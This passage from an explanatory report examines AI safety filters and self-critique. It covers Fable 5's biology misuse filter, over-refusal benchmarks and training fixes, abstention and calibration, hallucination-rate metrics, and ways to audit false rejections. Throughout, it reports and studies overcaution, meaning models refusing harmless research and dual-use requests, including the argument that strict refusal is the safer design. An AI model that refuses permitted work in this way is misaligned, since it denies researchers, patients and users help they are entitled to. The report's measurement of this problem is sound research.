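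Nobody has published figures for how many requests are dangerous or how often a missed one would lead to harm. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices did virology-related laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from the models, but many participants in both groups failed to finish, and the models did seem to help with some individual steps. The trial is weak evidence about Fable 5, a much stronger model, or about the trained and well-funded actors who worry Anthropic. It mainly shows that knowledge shown on a benchmark does not translate directly into success in a laboratory.

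Critics can also dispute the claim that a false rejection does little harm. A weaker answer may be good enough for a student, but losing access to the best model could delay a drug developer's treatment, which would harm patients as well as the developer. Anthropic itself says that AI's greatest opportunity to do good lies in biology and medicine. One of its examples is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks dual-use work will tend to block this kind of research. The verification programme reduces the harm, but only for researchers who can get in.

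Some users will leave for other models. Anthropic loses business when harmless users leave, and those users lose access to its best model. The block also does nothing to stop malicious users if they switch to an equally capable model with a weaker filter. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on Fable 5 offering help that other models cannot, an advantage that shrinks as competitors catch up. For this reason, Marshall and colleagues argue for a common minimum standard across developers. There is no published count of users who have left because of the filter.

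The company that sets the threshold also bears only part of the harm from the filter's errors. False rejections mostly harm researchers and patients, while misses mostly harm the public. A company that expects blame for an attack but none for a delayed cure will make its filter too strict, and one that mostly fears losing customers will make it too loose. A strict filter can be justified if misses do more harm than false rejections, but that does not show that a given company has chosen the right strictness. Outsiders could judge this better if developers published the rates of false rejections and misses for each group of users.

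### Whether catching more means refusing more

Researchers measured over-refusal well before Fable 5. XSTest, from 2023, tests models with harmless questions that share words with harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench compared 32 models in 2024. Marshall and colleagues recount that it found a strong correlation between blocking harmful prompts and rejecting harmless ones. This correlation reflects how developers had trained models up to then and does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable.

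Models that refuse dangerous biology prompts at similar rates can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on 141 research prompts, a third of them harmless, and separately on 15 that any model should refuse. Nine of the 22 models on its leaderboard refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. Among those nine, refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Informedness was 0.97 for Grok and 0.09 for Kimi, although their catch rates were about equal. The overall refusal rate is also misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 75% of all research prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 66%, but Sonnet had the higher informedness, 0.68 to 0.42.

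These results do not refute Anthropic's argument. There were only 15 dangerous prompts, so a model that refused all of them could still miss nearly a fifth of such prompts in general. The researchers also chose prompts with no defensive or medical justification, so a model could do very well on RefusalBench and still miss the dangerous requests that concern Anthropic most, which are those that look like legitimate research.

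The leaderboard has no entry for Fable 5, but it does include the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the harmless research prompts. The panel of judges for Opus 4.8 was partly different from the one used for most other models. A researcher whom the launch filter sent to Opus 4.8 might therefore still have received no answer, even though that model answered nearly all of Okonkwo's exam questions.

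Marshall and colleagues divide their benchmark's prompts more finely. Models should refuse to answer 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics for general users, and should answer 149 on dual-use research only for verified scientists. They should always answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects. Scoring the groups separately would show whether a developer had reduced over-refusal in harmless biology or had only made the model answer more dual-use prompts.

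### Reasoning about safety

In three papers from 2026, training chatbots to reason about safety had mixed effects on over-refusal. The models tested were small and did the refusing themselves, so the results apply only loosely to separate classifiers like Fable 5's.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models refused harmful requests more reliably with their reasoning switched off. Its method, PreSafe, trains a small classifier on the refusals of a safer model, such as the same model with reasoning off. The classifier's outputs then help train the reasoning model to judge a request before it starts to reason. The paper compares PreSafe with SafeChain and R2D, two earlier methods that train models on examples of safe reasoning. The table averages the results over six models.

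| Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 51.9% | 0.43 |
| SafeChain | 6.6% | 45.4% | 0.39 |
| R2D | 46.6% | 90.5% | 0.44 |
| PreSafe | 10.4% | 94.7% | 0.84 |

R2D nearly doubled the catch rate, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. Sensitivity (d′) calculated from these averages is about 1.4 with or without R2D, so the training mostly made the models stricter. PreSafe raised d′ to about 2.9. But the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, so refusing even 10% of them is a lot. The rate might be higher on a test like XSTest, which uses harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

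Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, want models to reason more freely before deciding. They argue that safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already reached. A model that never considers what a harmful reading of a question would involve may refuse as soon as it sees a suspicious word. During training, they reward the model for exploring the harmful reading in its reasoning, up to a limit, and separately for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they reward helpfulness.

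Their model scored 0.930 on a measure that combines safety on harmful prompts with willingness to answer harmless ones from XSTest and two newer benchmarks. A model trained the same way but without the reward for exploration scored 0.892. The measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so even a model that refused everything would score 0.71. The improvement is encouraging, but the combined score does not show how much of it came from fewer false rejections.

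The wording of refusals in training examples also affects how often models refuse harmless questions. Developers often train models on refusals that open with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on the same examples with the stock phrase removed. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 71% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 39%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Mistral 7B improved from 49% to 75% on XSTest, while its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 4% on the first test and from 0% to 6% on the second.

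This probably happens because models learn to link the stock phrase to particular words. When Kim and Kim kept the phrase only in training examples that contained the word "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as ones about photography, compared with 88% when no example had the phrase. Reasons that named the specific danger in each request worked better than general warnings and raised Llama's XSTest figure to 80%.

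On the test where Llama's safety fell, removing the phrase raised informedness from 0.37 to 0.65, so the model did not simply become more lenient. It accepted 4 more of every hundred harmful requests and wrongly rejected 32 fewer of every hundred harmless ones. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, the change is worthwhile unless accepting a harmful request does more than eight times as much harm as rejecting a harmless one. Most developers of a general chatbot might accept the change, but a developer who shares Anthropic's view of biological misuse would not.

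## Self-criticism that ends in not answering

A safety filter withholds an answer because the question looks dangerous, but a model can also withhold one because it doubts the answer is right. Most of the revision loops described so far had to end with an answer, so a model that found a fault it could not fix either kept its answer or guessed again. If the model is allowed to decline, self-criticism can keep it from giving wrong answers it cannot fix, but can also lead it to withhold right ones.

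Suppose a customer asks the online shop's model whether a pair of boots is waterproof, and the model has found only a review that mentions wet socks. If the model abstains, it replies that it does not know and passes the question to staff. If it hedges, it replies that the boots may offer some protection in certain conditions, which is true of almost any boots and does not help the customer. The model could instead reply that the boots are probably not waterproof, with a 20% chance that they are. The customer could then weigh those odds against the intended use, and might buy the boots for town but not for hill walking.

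That probability is calibrated if about 20% of the claims the model gives a 20% chance turn out to be true. Calibration alone does not make the numbers useful. A model that gets 64% of questions right is perfectly calibrated if it states 64% confidence every time, but readers couldn't use that number to tell which answers to trust.

Abstention is easy to count because it lowers coverage, the share of questions a system answers. A hedged reply still counts as an answer, so neither coverage nor the error rate reflects that it is less useful.

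### Forced answers and permission to abstain

*False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on 532 yes-or-no factual questions under three instructions. The first required an answer. The second, a cautious instruction, let the model abstain if the question was too vague to answer responsibly. The third, a self-critical instruction, told the model to check its own uncertainty within a single response and let it abstain. The model also stated the probability that it was right each time. The counts below are recalculated from the paper's rates.

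| Instruction | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error among answered questions | Wrong with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 100% | 340 | 192 | 36.1% | 112 |
| Cautious | 42.7% | 169 | 58 | 25.6% | 15 |
| Self-critical | 57.1% | 205 | 99 | 32.6% | 34 |

The self-critical instruction cut confident wrong answers by 70%. But it removed 135 right answers along with 93 wrong ones, and the remaining answers were only slightly more reliable than before. Skipping the same number of questions at random would have removed about 146 right answers and 82 wrong ones. As a filter, self-criticism caught 48% of the wrong answers and rejected 40% of the right ones, for an informedness of 0.09. The cautious instruction, which didn't ask for self-criticism, reached 0.20. These are net figures, because the model answered afresh under each instruction.

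Okutomi used a squared loss to combine both kinds of error. If the model states confidence p, the loss is (1 − p)² when the answer is right and p² when it is wrong, so at 90% confidence the loss is 0.01 or 0.81. An abstention has a loss of 0.25, the same as an answer at 50% confidence. Compared with forced answers, the self-critical instruction lowered the average loss by 0.028 and the cautious one by 0.039.

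Both gains depend on the penalty for abstaining. When Okutomi raised that penalty to 0.40, forced answers did better than either alternative, and the results imply a break-even point of about 0.32. The effect of self-criticism also varied by subject. It lowered the loss by about 0.10 on medical epidemiology and social statistics but raised it on entertainment, literature and technical standards. Self-criticism tended to help most where forced answers were most often wrong, much as revision loops do.

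### A full loop and a stricter gate

Okutomi also tried a full critique loop on 100 of the questions. The model answered, criticised its grounds for the answer, revised or abstained, and then stated its final confidence.

When it had to answer, the model got 60 questions right and 40 wrong, and it was at least 80% confident in all 40 errors. With the loop, it got 28 right and 15 wrong, and it was not that confident in any of the errors. With the simpler self-critical instruction, it got 34 right and 16 wrong, and it was at least 80% confident in all 16 errors. The loop reduced the loss by 0.038 and the simpler instruction by 0.039, but both confidence intervals include zero.

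Lower coverage, Okutomi's explanation, only partly accounts for the disappearance of confident errors. Compared with the simpler instruction, the loop made just one fewer error and mostly reported lower confidence in the errors it did make. This helps a user who sees the confidence figure, but not a customer who receives only the answer.

A later version used fixed rules to decide when to abstain. The model had to report specific obstacles, such as a vague comparison, missing current data, or an answer that changed after criticism, and any obstacle blocked the answer. On 335 questions set aside for testing, the rules let through 83 right answers and 84 wrong ones, so only about half the answers given were right. When forced to answer the same questions, the model was right 63% of the time. Confident errors fell from 70 to 5, but total errors fell only from 123 to 84. Either the rules withheld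 mostly right answers or the criticism turned some right answers into wrong ones.

The gate's average loss was 0.275, compared with 0.261 for forced answers. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0.250. When the gate also required at least 75% confidence, it answered only 45 questions, 36 of them correctly, and its loss fell to 0.237. The single self-critical instruction still did slightly better, at 0.228.

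One possible reason self-criticism struggles is that a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one. Okutomi tested three small open-weight models by adding slight random noise to the numerical form of each question and measuring how far the model's internal state moved. It moved only 0.4% to 6.1% further on confidently wrong answers than on confidently right ones. In two of the models, the difference was small enough for Okutomi to treat the two groups as equivalent, and in the third the test was inconclusive. A critic that looks for signs of instability would therefore probably miss many confident errors.

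These experiments used short questions with two possible answers, so a blind guess is right about half the time. Forced answering would look worse on open questions. A stronger model might also judge its own uncertainty better than GPT-4.1 mini did.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either an error or a blank. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess is then worth p points on average and a blank is worth zero, so even a wild guess is worthwhile. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a penalty for errors, set by a confidence target t that the instructions state openly. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and a blank still scores zero. Answering then pays on average when

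p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only if its confidence p exceeds the target t.

For t = 0.5, the penalty is 1. A model that is 70% confident expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points from answering, so it should answer. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9, and the same model expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points, so it should abstain. (The paper also lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

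Applied to Okutomi's counts, the choice of penalty changes which instruction comes out best.

| Instruction | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 340 | 148 | −1,388 |
| Cautious | 169 | 111 | −353 |
| Self-critical | 205 | 106 | −686 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forced answers score highest when errors carry no penalty or a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 9, never answering scores highest, because none of the three instructions brought accuracy on answered questions near 90%. The self-critical instruction outscores forced answers once the penalty for an error reaches about 1.5 times the credit for a right answer, but at that penalty the cautious instruction outscores both.

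The comparison is a little unfair because Okutomi did not tell the model the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the target so that a model can adjust. They accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but harm varies too much between uses for a general benchmark to capture.

Developers can also reward honest confidence during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong, with 0% confidence, avoids the penalty but earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence, and the user can decide whether that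 is high enough.

### What a hallucination rate leaves out

A model's score on AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. Unanswered questions count as zero, so this is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. When the test launched, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

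The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A model that answered every question and got 95% right would have a rate of 100%, while a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%.

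The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and leaves 40 blank. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns to answer 20 of the blank ones correctly, its rate rises to 10/30, or 33%, although it makes no new errors.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The table covers Argon and two other models from the October results. Some of the shares were calculated from the published rates and scores.

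| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 48 |

Argon rarely gave a wrong answer, but it failed to fully answer half of the questions. Per hundred questions, Opus got about 17 more right than Argon and about 15 more wrong, so Opus is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon is a better choice than Argon only if that ratio is below roughly four. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, Argon would score about 29 per hundred questions and Opus about −90.

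Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. If that ranking included the older Claude Fable 5.1, which led with 68% at the start of November, Astra answered at least about 68% of the questions correctly and at most about 19% wrongly, for a net score of 49 or more. Astra therefore probably has a slightly higher net score than Argon, even though its hallucination rate is 59% and Argon's is 4%. On the company's broader Intelligence Index, which also covers coding and science, Astra scores about 62 and Argon about 50. In that index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts twice as much as a low hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

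A lower hallucination rate can also be a real improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that Argon had the lowest rate of any leading model but was five points less accurate than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

### Hedges in longer answers

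In a long answer, such as a summary of the evidence for a medical treatment, a model can respond to criticism by hedging instead of abstaining or correcting anything. It can change "reduces" to "may reduce" and add that results vary. A critic that objects to overstatement would then have fewer objections, but the answer would be less informative. Most of the critique experiments described so far graded a verdict or a final answer, so they could not detect this kind of hedging.

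Okutomi reports an earlier prompt test on general, logic and reading questions, in which a generic request for self-criticism raised the share of responses that expressed uncertainty from 2.5% to 6.0%, while refusals fell from 16.5% to 14.5%. The model's average stated confidence barely changed, from 0.875 to 0.873, so the added hedges did not reflect greater doubt. The test is weak evidence about long answers because it did not include any, and it did not measure whether the hedged responses were less useful.

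Training often pushes models away from hedging. Developers commonly train a chatbot with a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one such model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with hedging words −1.86. Emphatic statements scored 0.82, so scores did not simply rise with certainty. The people whose preferences trained these models also rated hedged answers lower.

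In *One Bias After Another* (2026), four reward models scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one in only 25–47% of comparisons on multiple-choice maths questions. An intervention designed to remove this bias against hedging raised the share to 51–78%. Without a correction, training with these reward models could teach a model to drop even justified hedges.

Whether a hedge improves an answer depends on which claim it weakens. Suppose a long answer makes 20 claims, four of them false. If revision weakens all 20, the answer no longer states anything false outright, but its 16 true claims are weakened too. If revision weakens three of the false claims and one true one, the answer still firmly states 15 true claims and only one false one. Counting hedges would make the first revision look more careful, even though that revision treated true and false claims alike.

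## How to measure the whole error profile

A count of hedges, like a catch rate, measures only one side of a critic's effect. Measuring both sides on a test set is mostly counting. It is harder to find out what happened to rejected work once the critic is in use, and to compare the critic fairly with other uses of the same computing power.

### A matched test set

The team first needs items whose quality it already knows. Ideally, each item has a good and a flawed version, like the restaurant recommendations of Chen and colleagues, so that the critic cannot score well by reacting to topic or style. The team reports the catch rate and the false-rejection rate separately, each with a confidence interval. If the shop's moderate critic rejects 90 of 100 flawed drafts and 20 of 100 good ones, the 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small samples, are 83–94% for the catch rate and 13–29% for the false-rejection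 rate.

Intervals need to be wider when errors cluster. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims. The model wrongly credited 10.4% of missing claims but almost never overlooked one that was present. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of its 85 errors. Answers to the same question are therefore not independent evidence, so Zhu resampled whole questions to get an interval of 5.5–15.5% for the 10.4% rate.

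The error count should also include unreadable verdicts. Haiku's output was unreadable for 30 of the 210 answers. With a pass mark of five claims, its pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the other 180. If every unreadable verdict counts as a mistake, that falls to 79.5% of all 210.

Comparing two false-rejection rates takes more items than many studies use. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studies an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims in models' answers. It estimates that detecting a ten-point difference between rates of about 20–30% takes 292 good items in each condition.

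A matched set has the wrong share of flawed items by design, so it can't be used to estimate the base rate. Its items may also be unusually easy. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that when researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately, the cases tend to be clearer than those doctors see in practice. Planted bugs could likewise be easier to spot than real ones. Choosing hard cases on purpose distorts the rates the other way. In one of Crayton's conditions, 67% of the scorer's flags were right in a deliberately hard sample, compared with 96% in a balanced one. Hard cases are useful for finding failures, but estimating how common those failures are requires a representative sample.

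### The curve over thresholds

Two rates describe the critic at a single threshold. If the critic also gives each item a suspicion score, the team can calculate both rates at every threshold and plot one against the other. The area under this curve is the AUROC. Before choosing a threshold, the team can use the curve to see how a stricter or more lenient one would change both rates.

A single d′ describes the curve poorly when the spreads of evidence are unequal. Cacioli measured slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 on a version of the plot where equal spreads give a slope of 1. A critic with a slope of 0.6 might catch 62% of flaws while rejecting 2.3% of good work at one threshold, and catch 93% of flaws while rejecting 50% of good work at another. The usual formula gives a d′ of 2.3 at the first threshold and 1.5 at the second, although nothing else about the critic has changed. Cacioli's slopes come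 from small models' confidence in their own answers, so a critic's slope could differ.

The scores should come from one fixed set-up. Changing the temperature is a poor substitute for changing the threshold because it also changes what the model writes. When Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0, one model's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.86, but its share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Instructions are also unreliable. A prompt to be conservative barely changed the models' criterion, but it lowered their sensitivity and made them refuse 8–11% of questions.

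### What happens after the verdict

In a revision loop, the team also counts repairs, damage and miscorrections. It should measure separately how often the author model acts on valid criticism and how often it acts on mistaken criticism, because a bad reviewer can go unnoticed when the author model ignores it, as Tanveer's self-review showed.

The team also needs to know how often the critic rejects anything. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Reflexion, a method in which a model tries again only if it judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model accepted all 300 of its answers, 120 of which were wrong, so it never tried again. Reflexion still looked good for the compute it used, because it had become a single attempt.

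If a system can decline to answer, its accuracy should be reported with its coverage, the share of attempts on which it gives an answer. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of steps, has models judge each step, and then certifies the answer or declines. On 300 attempts at GPQA science questions, about 169 first answers were right. The system certified 105 answers, of which 92 were right. Accuracy rose from 56.3% to 87.6%, but coverage fell to 35%. Compared with giving every first answer, the system gave about 118 fewer wrong answers and 77 fewer right ones. These are net figures, because the system could replace its first answer. By this count, using the system is better if a wrong answer does more than about 0.65 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

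A system can fail to certify an answer without a critic rejecting it. In a separate run of 100 problems, 12 crashed and 60 ended because the system could not turn the answer into a valid chain of steps. In 52 of those 60, no judge saw the work, so changing the judges' threshold would have made no difference.

Finally, evaluators should check whether the critic identifies the real fault each time it rejects something. Chen and colleagues' auditors identified it in 98% of catches, but GPT-4o named the right type of bug in only 59% of Jin and Chen's cases. If a critic catches 90% of flaws and identifies the fault in 59% of those catches, it catches about 53% of flaws for the right reason. It catches the other 37% for the wrong reason. A gate still blocks those, but a revision loop sends the author model to fix something else.

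### How the base rate changes the verdict

The table applies the moderate critic's two rates, 90% and 20%, to 1,000 drafts when different shares are flawed.

| Share flawed | Flawed drafts caught | Flawed drafts missed | Good drafts rejected | Rejections that are right | Accuracy | F1 | Pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 100 | 82% | 85% | 0.86 | 0.22 false rejections |
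| 10% | 90 | 10 | 180 | 33% | 81% | 0.49 | 2 false rejections |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 198 | 4% | 80% | 0.08 | 22 false rejections |

When 50% of drafts are flawed, the critic is worth having even if a false rejection does four times as much harm as a miss. When only 1% are flawed, it rejects 22 good drafts for every flawed one it catches. A critic that passed its test on a balanced benchmark can therefore do more harm than good in use, and a useful critic can stop being worthwhile once a better author model makes fewer mistakes.

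The break-even point of 22 is uncertain because the two rates used to calculate it are uncertain. Given their intervals from the 200-item test set, it could be anywhere from about 14 to 35.

The simplest way to find the base rate is to label a random sample of work before the critic sees it. A team can also work backwards from the share of work the critic rejects, R, using a correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI judges:

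share flawed = (R − F) ÷ (H − F)

The formula divides by J, so the estimate becomes unstable when the critic is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. When flaws are rare, the estimate is also sensitive to small errors in F. At a base rate of 1%, the moderate critic rejects 20.7% of drafts, and the formula correctly returns 1%. If the team had measured F as 21% instead of 20%, the formula would return −0.4%. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a correction based on three labels pushed three of four estimates below zero.

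A low rejection rate doesn't prove that the work is good. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge in commercial use that caught only about a fifth of known kinds of failure. If such a judge flags nothing, the true failure rate could still be high.

### Why missed approvals stay hidden

A customer may complain when the shop's critic accepts a wrong reply. But when the critic rejects a good one, a member of staff writes another, and nobody learns that the first would have been fine. So a team that adjusts its critic only in response to complaints will tend to make it stricter.

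*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person, so past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can study. This matters for AI because, as *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains, the evidence for judging a new system comes from the process it is meant to improve.

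Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for it in 1983. It arises because doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in patients whose screening test looks abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

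Among patients who had biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%, and correctly clears 35 of 60 healthy patients, or 58%. The correction scales these results up to everyone the scan flagged and everyone it cleared. Among flagged patients, 50 cancers in 75 biopsies becomes about 67 in 100 patients. Among cleared patients, 5 in 40 becomes 50 in 400. The scan therefore catches about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, and clears 91% of healthy patients. Counting only patients with biopsies overstated the scan's sensitivity and understated its specificity.

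Verification bias is an easy mistake to make. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

The correction assumes that only the test result influenced who had a biopsy. A team that checks only the rejections users appeal breaks that assumption, because people probably appeal more often when they have a good case. No correction can help with a kind of work that nobody ever checks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of an observed outcome. Checking a random sample of rejections satisfies both conditions.

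### A random audit

Suppose the critic rejects 200 of 1,000 drafts in a week. The shop picks 50 of the 200 at random, has staff judge them, and finds that 40 were good. The best estimate is that 80% of the rejections, or 160 drafts, were good. The 95% interval runs from 67% to 89%, or about 134 to 178 drafts. This interval is slightly too wide because the shop checked a quarter of the rejections.

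To turn that count into error rates, the shop also has to audit accepted drafts. If it checks 50 of the 800 and finds one flawed, it can estimate 16 misses, but that result is compatible with anything from 3 to 84. The estimated false-rejection rate is 160 out of 944 good drafts, or 17%, and it stays between 16% and 19% across that range. The estimated catch rate is 40 out of 56 flawed drafts, or 71%, but this figure is nearly useless because the same range puts it anywhere between 32% and 93%.

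Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in screening studies. In their example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 patients with normal scans would raise the corrected catch rate from 77% to 87%. So when flaws are rare, a modest audit can measure a critic's false rejections well, but measuring its misses requires a much larger sample of accepted work or a test set with known flaws.

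The people who check the drafts should not know the critic's verdict, because it could sway their own. An easy way to hide it is to mix accepted and rejected drafts together. Where a mistake does little harm, the operator could also release a small random share of rejected drafts and see what happens. That would be too risky for a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions.

### Comparisons at equal cost

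A fair test runs the system with and without the critic on the same items. The comparison then depends only on the items whose outcome changes. Tanveer's self-review repaired nine answers and damaged three. If repair and damage were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 14.6% of the time, which is the paper's p-value. A split of 12 to 0, as with gpt-oss-20b, would occur about once in 2,000 trials. The number of changed items therefore matters more than the size of the test set, and the 50-task pilot for interrupting agents had few changed items.

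The critic also uses computing power that the author model could use for more attempts. Mirzaei counted the tokens that seven methods used, including those for criticism, and compared each method with a majority vote that used the same number. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and each test had 150 maths problems. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting, and in ten the method was reliably worse. In all ten, the model inspected its own output. A test this size usually can't detect differences smaller than five or six points, so the study could have missed small gains.

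One of Mirzaei's comparisons isolates the effect of judging. The model wrote eight answers, then either picked the best itself or left the choice to a vote. On competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% by picking and 69.3% by voting. At 7 billion parameters, the gap was one or two points, too small to distinguish from zero. The critics were copies of the model that wrote the answers, with no training as critics, so a trained or stronger critic might do better.

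A comparison that uses voting as a baseline should also include a single attempt, because voting can make errors more likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) shows that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win, and that this happened on most hard science problems for small models.

Systems that can reject or abstain also need to be compared at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions they answer. Otherwise, the stricter system may look more accurate because it answers only easy questions. Gupta and colleagues matched both output tokens and coverage. Their verifier used about as many output tokens as eight attempts at each problem, so they compared it with voting, which uses agreement among eight attempts. Each system answered 35% of the questions. The verifier was right on 87.6% of its answers and voting on 82.9%. The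 interval for the 4.8-point difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the test does not show which is better.

A critic can also choose among several attempts, and there its two errors have different effects. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right. In the model of *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the system submits a random attempt from those the critic accepted. The chance that this attempt is right is

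(1 − F)p ÷ [(1 − F)p + (1 − H)(1 − p)]

With the moderate critic, 89% of accepted attempts are right if half of all attempts are right, but 47% are if one in ten is. Allowing more attempts makes the critic more likely to accept something, but it cannot raise the success rate above that percentage. False acceptances largely determine this limit, while false rejections mostly increase the number of attempts needed.

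### What single numbers leave out

In the base-rate table, the critic's accuracy barely changes as flaws become rarer. At a base rate of 1%, a gate that accepted everything would be 99% accurate, compared with 80% for the critic. F1, which ignores the good work that the critic correctly accepts, falls from 0.86 to 0.08 even though the critic has not changed.

A pooled score can also hide a high error rate on some kinds of prompt. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.916 over six kinds of prompt, but the share of sound answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) to 33.3% (7 of 21). The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so more data should be collected to test whether they are real.

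Unlike AUROC, informedness (J) describes the threshold in use, but it leaves out the base rate and how serious each kind of error is. J is 0.70 in every row of the table, although the rows range from a critic that is clearly worthwhile to one that often is not. Collot and colleagues recommend J for a different task, comparing how often two models misbehave. The difference a judge measures is the true difference multiplied by J, so with a J of 0.7 a real gap of ten points appears as seven. The judge with the highest J therefore gives the clearest signal for that comparison, but it is not necessarily the best gate.

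Reliability statistics from educational testing can mislead even more, because some of them hardly depend on the judge. Zhu calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. It was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free labels. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Another statistic, the dependability index, was only 0.54 to 0.68 for a perfect judge. Zhu's remedy is to calculate any such statistic on the error-free labels too, because if the result is about the same, the statistic is not measuring the judge.

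Error rates for each checklist item are more useful because a team can see which items to rewrite first. Five of the 130 items on Zhu's checklist accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors.

### Wrong labels and the choice of costs

All these measurements assume the reference labels are right. When Cacioli checked a sample of automatic grades by hand, the grader had failed to recognize 30.1% of the correct answers, mostly because its list of accepted answers was incomplete or the model's answers were wordy.

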